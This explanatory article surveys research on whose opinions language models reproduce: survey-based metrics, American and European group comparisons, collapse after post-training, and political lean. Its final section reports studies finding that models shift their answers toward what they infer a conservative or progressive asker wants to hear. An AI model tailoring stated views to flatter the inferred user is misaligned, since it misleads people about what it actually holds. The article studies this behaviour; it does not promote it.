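# Which humans' opinions and values language models reproduce

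## What it means for a model to reproduce someone's opinion

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. When people ask chatbots about subjects such as abortion, immigration and God, the answers are closer to the views of some groups than to those of others. Researchers measure how close by giving a model multiple-choice questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with those of people who took the same survey.

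Researchers compare models' opinions with people's for several reasons. A model's answer to a question with no correct answer can still influence the reader, and this concern led Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) to build a large test from American polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Some social scientists use models in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. Some people in AI safety also hope that a system might behave well by following the values it has absorbed from human writing, which is hard to assess without specifying which humans' values those are.

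### From text predictor to assistant

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually start by collecting and filtering an enormous body of text, then pre-train the model on it. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with smaller probabilities for thousands of other tokens. Most of the training text comes from the web. In Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, 85.3% comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

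This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. It might continue a question with an answer, or with a second question, as on an exam paper. It has learned to continue both sermons and party manifestos, so its "opinion" on a survey question is a prediction of what text would follow that question in the kind of document where it appears.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the stage called fine-tuning on examples, the model goes on predicting the next token, but now on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to treat a request as a request. Preference training comes after that. People compare several responses to the same prompt, developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. (Some methods skip the reward model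 and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons, and sometimes another AI system makes the comparisons in place of people.)

For the recipe's best-known early use, OpenAI hired only 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune the model on examples and 33,000 to train the reward model. They acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of those labelers and of the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

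Language models are now trained in more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models are pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and then on long documents. Post-training consists of fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning that includes tasks with checkable answers. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage, before post-training. This matters for comparisons between base models and assistants, because a recent base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, making it a less pure record of what people write than its name suggests.

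### The people on the other side of the comparison

Santurkar and colleagues took their human answers from the panel described in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Pew started the panel in 2014, and it consists of roughly 10,000 American adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly, in English or Spanish. Pew draws home addresses at random from the postal service's list and invites one adult from each household, so nobody can volunteer. It then weights the answers so that groups who respond less often still count in proportion to their numbers. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 of these polls and worked out how the whole sample and 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65, answered them. They named the resulting dataset OpinionQA.

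Comparisons between countries usually use the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, with seven waves by 2020, and has covered almost 120 societies. In each society, a nationally representative sample answers a standard questionnaire on religion, democracy, family, gender equality, immigration and many other topics. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 353 questions from the survey's seventh wave with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys.

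The European Social Survey covers a smaller area more often. It dates from 2001 and draws a new sample every two years in more than thirty nations, according to its *About ESS*. Its interviewers have traditionally visited people in person, but according to its *Data Collection*, half of each national sample will fill in a web or paper form in the 2025/26 round, and everyone will in 2027/28. This will make the respondents' situation slightly more like a model's, since a model doesn't face an interviewer either.

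These surveys were carefully designed to study people, but they may not measure the same thing in a language model. Durmus and colleagues say that the surveys' validity for language models is limited. A national average also doesn't show the disagreement within a country.

Papers on the subject often describe models' answers as WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The term comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), in which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan criticized other psychologists for testing American undergraduates and generalizing to all humans. They cited a count of the samples in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries with 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed experiments comparing societies, on matters from visual illusions to fairness in dividing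 money, and found that people from WEIRD societies were often outliers.

The word "WEIRD" now appears in this literature mostly in discussions of values, but Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their 2010 review. They wanted cases where everyone had assumed uniformity, and psychologists already expected values to differ between societies. WEIRD is fair shorthand for where a model's values sit among the world's countries, though the review that introduced the term provides very little of the evidence for that finding.

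### Putting the question to a model

Santurkar and colleagues presented each question as it would appear on a survey form, with lettered options and a blank for the answer. In the default condition, the model received nothing else. To steer the model, they added an identity to the prompt in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, such as one about party affiliation; as a short biographical statement; or as an instruction to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a named country would respond, and in another condition they translated the questions.

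Researchers want an answer distribution, which is the share of answers that falls on each option. For a population, this is the percentage of people who chose each option, and for a model, it is the probability that the model chooses it. There are two common ways to find that probability.

Researchers can calculate a model's distribution of answers to a multiple-choice question directly from its token probabilities. The model has a probability for every token that could fill the blank, and the researcher looks up only those for the answer letters. Suppose a model puts 0.36 on A, 0.18 on B, 0.03 each on C and D, 0.20 on E ("refuse to answer"), and the remaining 0.20 on other words. The four substantive options add up to 0.60, and dividing each by that total gives an answer distribution of 60/30/5/5%. Santurkar and colleagues handled refusal separately, as a share of all the lettered options,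 which here is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. Rescaling the four options gives a tidy distribution even when the model would hardly ever pick a letter, so it can make a model that rarely answers look opinionated.

The alternative is to ask the question many times and count the answers. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) calculates an option's share by dividing the number of valid answers that chose it by the total number of valid answers. This takes more computing, but it works where a provider does not disclose full token probabilities. It also suits models that write out reasoning before they answer, because their first token is not the answer. The results depend on temperature, a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the program draws a token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so repeated one-letter answers will settle towards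 the distribution that the token probabilities give. Lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely. Close to 0, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards option A will answer A almost every time, so the count will not show how close the split was.

Even without that distortion, models after post-training tend to put most of their probability on one option. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, and it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy.

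A 60/40 split in a model's answers means that one program might give either answer, not that people disagree, as it would in a survey. Comparing the two splits is still reasonable, as long as nobody concludes that the model contains a group of people with different opinions.

### Scoring the resemblance

To turn two answer distributions into one score, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. Picture the distributions as heaps of sand on a row of numbered spots, one for each option. The distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the number of spots it travels. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

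opinion match = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. A perfect match is 1. The papers call this quantity "alignment".

They chose this distance because survey options usually have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but the two would be equally wrong under a measure that ignores order. Some options don't fit the order, so they exclude refusals and give a final option such as "neither" the average position of the others.

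Durmus and colleagues instead used 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is calculated by averaging the two distributions, measuring how far each departs from that average, and combining the results. The score doesn't depend on the order of the answer options, and it falls sharply when a model gives no probability to an option that many people chose.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose people answer a four-option question 40/30/20/10%. If a model always picks option 2, matching the human distribution means moving 60% of its answers by one option and 10% by two, so the distance is 0.8 and the match is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. A model that answers 10/20/30/40% has a distance of 1.0 and a match of 0.67. The table adds a model that spreads its answers evenly and a column for the Jensen–Shannon score (using base-2 logarithms, so that it also runs from 0 to 1).

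| Model's answers | Wasserstein distance | Opinion match | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 2 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 10/20/30/40% | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 25/25/25/25% | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

So the model with no variety beats the 10/20/30/40% model on opinion match but loses to it by a wide margin on the other score. The average human answer is exactly 2.0, and a model that always picks option 2 matches that average. The 10/20/30/40% model has as much variety as the people do, but its distribution is the mirror image of theirs. Opinion match depends mostly on where the answers fall on the scale, and it does not measure variety. Anyone who cares about variety has to report it separately, for instance as the variance of the answers.

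The table also shows why a raw score needs a baseline, such as the score of an even spread or the match between two human groups. An even spread uses no information about anybody, yet it scores 0.83 on this question, higher than a model with a match of 0.7 or 0.8. Even the worst possible model, which always picks option 4, scores 0.33.

### Three things that "reflects" can mean

A claim that a model reflects a group's views could mean that the model's default answers resemble the group's, that it answers like the group when told to, or that it can correctly state what the group thinks. These are separate abilities, though they sound like degrees of the same one.

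Durmus and colleagues used a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians in the survey chose "morally unacceptable". Here are the percentages that three invented models would give for that option.

| | No identity given | Told to answer as a Russian | Asked what share of Russians say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31% | 74% | 70% |
| Model B | 1% | 31% | 70% |
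| Model C | 1% | 74% | 31% |

Model A resembles Russians on this option only when the prompt doesn't mention Russia. Model B imitates Russians well but can't report the national percentages. Most Russians can't either, though they can still answer as Russians. Model C reports the percentage correctly but produces a caricature when asked to answer as a Russian.

The figures of 1% and 74% are close to real ones. By default, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested assigned 0.8% to "morally unacceptable" and 67.3% to "depends on the situation". When they asked it to respond as someone from Russia would, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9% and "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5%, although it was the most common answer among Russians, at 42.1%. About 31% of Americans also chose "morally unacceptable", so Model A's default answer resembles American opinion as much as Russian opinion.

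Model C's pattern is common. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models exactly how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were well off the stated bias. The same models did much better when asked to write down the percentages or write out a run of 30 flips. The researchers then tested the models on real groups, with questions on American politics, global issues and which books people would like to read. They scored the models by total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the group's. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average, its runs of 30 answers by 0.278, and its token probabilities by 0.550. GPT-4 was among the best in the test when judged by its stated percentages, but its token probabilities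 were less accurate than an even spread over the options, which uses no information about the group and was off by 0.363.

Part of that failure was overconfidence. Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities cut the error to 0.273, but the same change barely helped Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469. A gap between stating opinions and imitating them remained even when token probabilities weren't used. Anthropic's Opus stated the most accurate percentages of any model, but its runs of 30 answers had about 44% more error than those percentages. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

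Newer studies found similar results. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared distributions that models stated directly with distributions built up from their individual answers, using nine behavioural-science tasks. The stated distributions tended to be closer to the human ones. Models that did well at one also tended to do well at the other, so the abilities are at least related. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) looked at choices of travel destination. Asking for one choice at a time produced almost no variety at either of two temperatures, while asking once for the whole distribution produced plenty.

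Results like these have made stated percentages attractive as a research method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them throughout, on the ground that they fit human data best. The method is sensible for finding out what a model can report about a population, but it gives weaker evidence about the model's default answers. A default answer is what someone will usually get when they ask a chatbot whether sex before marriage is wrong.

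## Which groups within a country the answers resemble

A model's representativeness is the opinion match between its default answers and those of a population or a group within it. A single model therefore has separate scores for Americans, American widows and Americans who earn over $100,000. Santurkar and colleagues calculated these scores for nine models, using the American public and 60 groups within it. The models are long obsolete, but later studies still repeat the study's design or criticize it.

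### Nine models and sixty American groups

Four of the nine models were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The other five had some post-training. The most useful pair to compare is davinci, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model tuned with human feedback.

None of the nine models matched the American public very well. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues also calculated how well each of the 60 groups matched the public, and every group matched it better than any model did. This comparison slightly favours the groups, because each group is part of the public, and women make up half of it. But Hindus are a tiny share of Americans, and they still matched the public better than any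 model did.

OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to suit people better, yet it matched the public less well than davinci did. Its scores for individual groups are also lower, and different groups score highest. The table includes ada, the smallest model in the study.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
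| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes and little schooling. With text-davinci-003 the order reversed, and the answers were closest to those of liberals, the rich and the highly educated. AI21's tuned model kept the base models' pattern, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

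The gap between liberal and very conservative respondents for text-davinci-003 is 0.06. On a four-option question, moving 18% of one group's answers one option further from the model's would make a difference of that size. For davinci, the range across the five ideologies is 0.024, equivalent to moving about 7% of answers by one option. These differences are small, but they are averages over all the questions, many of which cover topics like how often people worry about debt, where ideology probably matters little. The gaps on abortion or guns are likely to be larger.

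The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matches every group's opinions less closely than davinci does. The match is 0.053 lower for liberals and 0.111 lower for very conservative people, about twice the drop. People often describe this change as a move towards liberals, but that is true only relative to other groups.

Santurkar and colleagues also named people over 65, the widowed, and those who attend religious services very often as groups that all the models matched poorly, but the scores only partly support this. All four base models matched the over-65s clearly worse than the young, but text-davinci-003's scores for the oldest and youngest groups differ by 0.002. The widowed had the lowest score of any marital group in every base model and shared the lowest score in text-davinci-003. People who attend services more than once a week had the lowest score of any attendance group in text-davinci-003,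 but in all four base models, people who never attend had very slightly lower scores.

### Groups that spread their answers evenly

The base models' resemblance to some groups may reflect how evenly those groups' answers are spread over the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. They asked each question with the answer options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. After this correction, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. The researchers did the same with the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and found that models matched a group better the more evenly that group's answers were spread.

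For example, if a model spreads its answers evenly over four options, its opinion match is 0.93 with a group that answers 30/30/20/20% and 0.73 with a group that answers 60/20/10/10%. The model looks as though it represents the first group, even though its answers contain no information about either group.

On the Pew questions, the groups with the most even answers were people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues found that these same groups were closest to the base models. Among age groups and marital groups, the over-65s and the widowed had the least even answers. So the base models may resemble poorer and moderate Americans only because of how those Americans fill in surveys. The scores for ada fit this explanation well. It has 350 million parameters, 500 times fewer than davinci, and it was the only model that didn't get closer to groups when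 told to answer as them. Yet it scored higher than any other model with every ideological and income group. Since ada is the weakest model, its high scores more plausibly come from very even answers than from an accurate picture of American opinion.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift in OpenAI's tuned models could be an artifact too, but this part of their case is weaker. Evenly spread answers would most resemble those of moderates, as the base models' answers do, whereas text-davinci-003's answers were far from even and most resembled those of liberals. Santurkar and colleagues had also rerun their whole analysis with the options in a random order. Shuffling once per question stops a preference for the first option from favouring the same group throughout the survey, though it doesn't cancel that preference on any single question. With the options shuffled, the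 gap between liberals and the very conservative grew slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069.

It therefore seems reasonable to keep the finding about text-davinci-003 but drop most of the finding about base models. The next section covers the separate question of whether current models lean the same way in party politics.

### Collapse onto the most common answer

Although text-davinci-003 appears to lean liberal, it matches liberals worse than davinci does because it typically puts more than 99% of its probability on a single option. When asked about Joe Biden, it gave approval a probability of over 99%, but the share of Democrats who approved of him was far lower.

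To check whether this had lowered the scores, Santurkar and colleagues built an artificial version of each ideological group in which everybody gives the group's most common answer. They compared the models with the real and artificial groups on contentious topics. Unlike the other models, text-davinci-003 was close to the artificial liberals and moderates. It leaves out Democrats who disagree with the majority of Democrats, so comparing only the most common answers would make it seem to represent Democrats much better than it does.

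Post-training also moves newer models' answers further from people's. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent base models with their post-trained versions on 59 of Pew's economic questions. To avoid effects of option order, the researchers let the models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and had another model sort the replies into the survey's categories. The models answered once with no assigned identity and then as members of six groups, including Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes. The base models were closer to the human answers in every case. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.443 before post-training and 0.643 after, while an even spread across the categories would have scored 0.582. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than an even spread,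 even though the researchers had set the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

They also measured how far apart the six groups were from each other. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. One would expect collapse to widen the differences, because real groups mostly overlap and a model that always gives each group's majority answer removes the overlap. If 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a policy, such a model turns a difference of 10 points into one of 100.

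All of these were fairly small models with published weights, because companies no longer release the base versions of their strongest models. But size doesn't seem to cure the problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol answered five Pew questions as a range of invented Americans, and on three of them 97 to 100% of these people gave the same answer. (Those are answers under assigned identities, and a later section deals with what this does to simulated samples.)

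### Telling the model whom to answer for

A skewed default might not matter much if a prompt could correct it. Santurkar and colleagues tested this, which they call steerability, on 500 questions on which groups often disagree. They told each model to answer as a member of one of 22 groups and measured how closely its answers matched that group's opinions. They gave the identity in three ways and, for each question, kept the best match. This favors the models, since an ordinary user wouldn't know which wording worked best.

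Most models got closer to the groups they were imitating, but by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had matched badly at first still matched worse than the rest. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 when told to answer as a liberal and 0.748 as a conservative. Text-davinci-002 matched the two parties most evenly, with 0.817 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans. Base davinci scored higher than both models, with 0.840 and 0.832, probably because its answers stayed more varied.

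Steering is useful even when the gaps remain, because it distinguishes a model that never learned a group's views from one that learned them but doesn't reflect them by default. If a model had never learned what conservatives think, the prompt should not have brought its answers closer to theirs. It did, so the model had some knowledge of their views that its default answers didn't reflect.

Current models can often predict which way groups differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 stated percentages rather than answering in character, and they got the direction right for about 79 to 83% of 382 differences between groups. The scoring counts a difference as half right when the model gives exactly the national figure, which happened for 14 to 20% of the differences.

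### Liberal on most things, conservative on religion

An overall score can also hide differences between topics. Santurkar and colleagues sorted their questions into 23 broad topics and identified the group each model matched best on each topic. They define consistency as the share of topics on which that group is also the model's best match overall, averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. A model whose answers were closest to those of liberals on every topic would score 1 for ideology.

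The scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, so its nearest group differed from its usual one on more than four topics in ten. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues call this a patchwork and note that people's opinions are often inconsistent in the same way.

Consistency is a crude measure. It counts only the top group on each topic, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1. When all groups score within 0.02 of each other, as they often do for base models, changing a few questions could easily change the top group on a given topic. The most consistent model was ada, which again suggests that a model can score high on this measure by giving flat answers. The finding about religion is more useful because it means that "the model is liberal" is a summary of many topics,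 and a user who asks mainly about one of them may see something else.

### Europeans and newer models

For three years after the American study, most researchers who compared models with survey respondents grouped the respondents by country. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) returned to comparing models with groups within countries. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and 15 social variables, from education to time spent online. They asked ten models each question 20 times in English. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large.

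Their score works differently from opinion match. They take a model's most frequent answer out of the 20 and compare it with each respondent separately:

match with one person on one question = 1 − (points between the two answers) / (number of options)

They then average this over questions and over the people in a group. Because a model gives only one answer to each question, it can't score 1 with a group whose members disagree. The scores therefore can't be compared with the American ones, but differences between groups can still show which group's answers the model more closely matches.

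Overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Most models showed a similar pattern across groups, so Wightman and colleagues mainly report how far each group is from a model's overall score, averaged over the ten models. The models' answers matched those of people with more education better, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. They also matched people with higher incomes and people in white-collar jobs better, and unemployed people worse. The difference between people who find it easiest and hardest to live on their household income was 0.0385.

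Match scores varied more by religion than by any other social variable, and the more religious people were, the less closely the models' answers matched theirs. Muslims scored 0.035 below the average, the lowest of any social group, and Protestants scored 0.051 above the lowest-scoring denominations. On a five-option question, 0.051 is about a quarter of an option. Wightman and colleagues suspect that a handful of questions cause the religious gap, because the survey asks about gender equality and gay and lesbian rights, and most models either give answers that support equal rights or don't answer. If so, the models differ from religious Europeans mostly on sex and gender, and the gap would be smaller in a survey on other topics.

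Age gave the least clear result. On average, the models' answers matched those of the youngest and oldest people least well, but this average combines models with quite different patterns, so how well older people are matched depends on the model. These results don't support the earlier idea that models in general match older people poorly.

The skew of text-davinci-003 towards educated and well-off people reappears in newer models, from several companies and on another continent. This is the best evidence that the skew wasn't peculiar to one OpenAI model or to American politics.

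Still, these variables only partly predict how well a model matches any one person. In Wightman and colleagues' analysis, country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in how well a model matched each respondent. That was about as much as all 15 social variables combined, or more. Country and the social variables, which include schooling, income, job, age and religion, together explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. Many poor, religious people match these models better than many rich, secular people do.

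For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained far less on the 21 questions that describe a person and ask "how much is this like you?" than on the fuller set. These 21 questions cover general aims in life, such as being rich or helping others. The fuller set also includes trust in the European Parliament and worry about climate change, which depend more on national politics.

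Refusals hardly mattered in the American study, where text-davinci-003 refused about 2% of the time and people 1.5%. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer 20.8% of the time, against 4.6% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Mistral Large. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model had never answered, including where people place themselves between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Dropping these questions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 and left Claude Opus 4.7's almost unchanged.

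The eight lost questions were mostly either more controversial or about particular institutions, so the real gaps between groups may be larger than the published ones. The differences between groups held up when the researchers checked how much the results depended on which answers they happened to get. But that check could only remove more questions, not restore the eight, and no one can say which groups a model would have been closest to on a question it never answers.

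### Matching everyone and being nobody

Claude Opus 4.7 matched Europeans best, by a wide margin. Even after subtracting the average shortfall of 0.035 for Muslims, its match with them would be about 0.71, far higher than GPT-5.5's match with Europeans in general. Claude Opus 4.7 may represent nearly everyone better, or it may score higher because it often picks the middle of the scale.

Two invented groups answer a question with five options. In group A, 40% choose the first option, 30% the second, 15% the third, 10% the fourth and 5% the fifth. In group B, these percentages are reversed. Here is how three ways of answering would do on Wightman and colleagues' score.

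| Who is answering | Match with group A | Match with group B |
|---|---|---|
| A model that always picks the middle option | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| A random member of group A | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| A model that always gives group A's most common answer | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The middle-option model matches each group almost exactly as well as a member of that group does, even though only 15% of either group chose the middle. Averaged across the two groups, it scores much better than the model with a definite opinion, because a model scores well by being close to many people's answers and the middle of a scale is never very far from any answer. A reader couldn't tell from the score that the model has no opinion.

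Wightman and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large in their main text, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large in an appendix, as models that tend to answer in the middle of the scale. These three models have the highest overall scores of the ten. The researchers also scored an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. It matched some groups better than others because some groups avoid the ends of the scale, but its pattern differed too much from the real one to explain the main findings on class and religion. The comparison between groups therefore holds up fairly well, but the comparison between models doesn't, and a ranking of models by overall match may largely reflect how cautiously they answer.

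The score does not detect this because it compares answers one question at a time. Someone in the middle on immigration usually has a firm view on something else, so hardly anyone is in the middle on everything. It takes looking at the answers together to see that the full set matches no one's views.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in a single space with ten dimensions, one for each of ten basic values such as security, tradition and achievement. Most of the models were further from even the nearest country than the two most different national groups were from each other (0.484). Of the 21 models that the researchers looked at closely, 11 gave less varied answers than the least varied national group. About 92% of the squared distance came from the models' average position and the rest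 from their lack of variety, so making the answers more random would not have brought the models much closer to any country.

These models clustered towards one edge of the human range rather than in the middle, and many were closest to a type of person, keen on novelty and independence, that made up about a tenth of the respondents. A model can therefore belong to no group either because it avoids every strong answer or because it combines strong answers in a way no population does. In both cases, some group will always be the closest, even though the model doesn't belong to it.

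## Political lean and how it depends on who asks

Some researchers call a model left-leaning because of its score on a political quiz. Others compare its answers with those of a party's voters, or have it vote on real proposals and compare its votes with the parties' recommendations. These methods measure different things, so the same model can be left-leaning by one and centrist by another.

The best-known quiz is the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire from 2001 that asks how strongly someone agrees or disagrees with 62 statements and converts the answers into an economic score and a social score. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out its unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. In their reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects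 neither. The scoring rule sets the centre of the chart, so the centre needn't match the average position of any actual public. Random answers also average out to the centre, so a weak model can look moderate.

Researchers can measure a model's political lean without deciding which answers are left-wing by calculating how far its answers are from those of each party's supporters and counting the questions on which each party is closer. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support a proposal. A model that always supports it is closer to the Democrats (20 points away instead of 45), even though most Republicans support it too. A model that supports it half the time is closer to the Republicans. The halfway point between the parties is 67.5% support, so an even split isn't neutral on this question.

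A vote on a real proposal allows only Yes or No, and a model's apparent lean depends on which proposals get onto the ballot. If left-wing parties propose most of the changes, a model that rejects everything will agree more often with the right, even if it endorses left-wing principles in a quiz.

The early studies mostly used quizzes. Hartmann and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT was left-libertarian and pro-environmental, and Rozado reported a left lean in a series of papers covering 15 political tests and 24 models, according to the literature review in Barmettler (2026), *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. Later researchers found the same lean by different methods. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in what models wrote about contentious topics. *Whose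 Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most of the models favoured posts by American Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans, although many of their reactions changed with the prompt. This measure mixes policy with tone, since one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, consistently opposed "partisan political accusations", among other things.

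### A conservative asks the same question

Political quizzes usually give a model no information about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether that affects the answers. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. For the poll questions, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance from each model's answer to the answers of Democrats and of Republicans.

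They then gave the models the two quizzes and the 500 poll questions that most divide the parties, under six conditions. In one condition the question stood alone, and in the other five a sentence about the asker came first. The experiment produced 30,990 responses, one for each combination of question, model and condition.

When told nothing about the asker, all six models scored left of centre on both quizzes. They were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all the poll questions, and on 70 to 77% of the 500 partisan ones. A habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain the Political Compass scores. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in that test, so a model that agreed with all of them would score slightly right of centre.

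The answers changed a lot when the prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table compares this condition with the default and with the same sentence from a progressive Democrat. The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, in which each model first stated which option the asker wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
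|---|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of the centre. GPT-4o stayed to the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2.

The progressive asker had much less effect. On average the models moved 0.010 closer to Democrats' answers for the progressive and 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers for the conservative, which gives Törnberg and Schimmel their headline ratio of eight to one. That ratio is fragile because the smaller number is so close to zero. When they ran the experiment three more times and averaged all four runs, only the shift for the conservative remained, at about the same size. Counting questions makes the contrast look smaller, at 10 to 17 points for the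 progressive and 28 to 62 for the conservative, because a slight movement can change which party is closer on a question where the two were almost equally close.

### Are the default answers meant for a liberal researcher?

Models often adjust their answers to what a user seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this happens even when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. They think a survey question on its own suggests an academic who expects liberal answers, so the model gives them, and saying that the asker is progressive changes little. Their main evidence is that the models identified the Democratic answer as the one the unnamed asker wanted 75% of the time, and the Republican answer 11% of the time. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of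 the multiple-choice format.

But a ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry. Taking the middle of each range, the models were by default closer to Democrats on about 73.5% of questions, a share that can rise by only 26.5 points but fall by 73.5. The progressive asker raised it by about 15.5 points, or 58% of the available room, and the conservative asker lowered it by about 45 points, or 61%. Measured as a percentage of the available room, the two effects are nearly the same size. Distances have a limit too, because on most questions a model gave the same letter in every run and so couldn't fully match a party whose supporters were divided.

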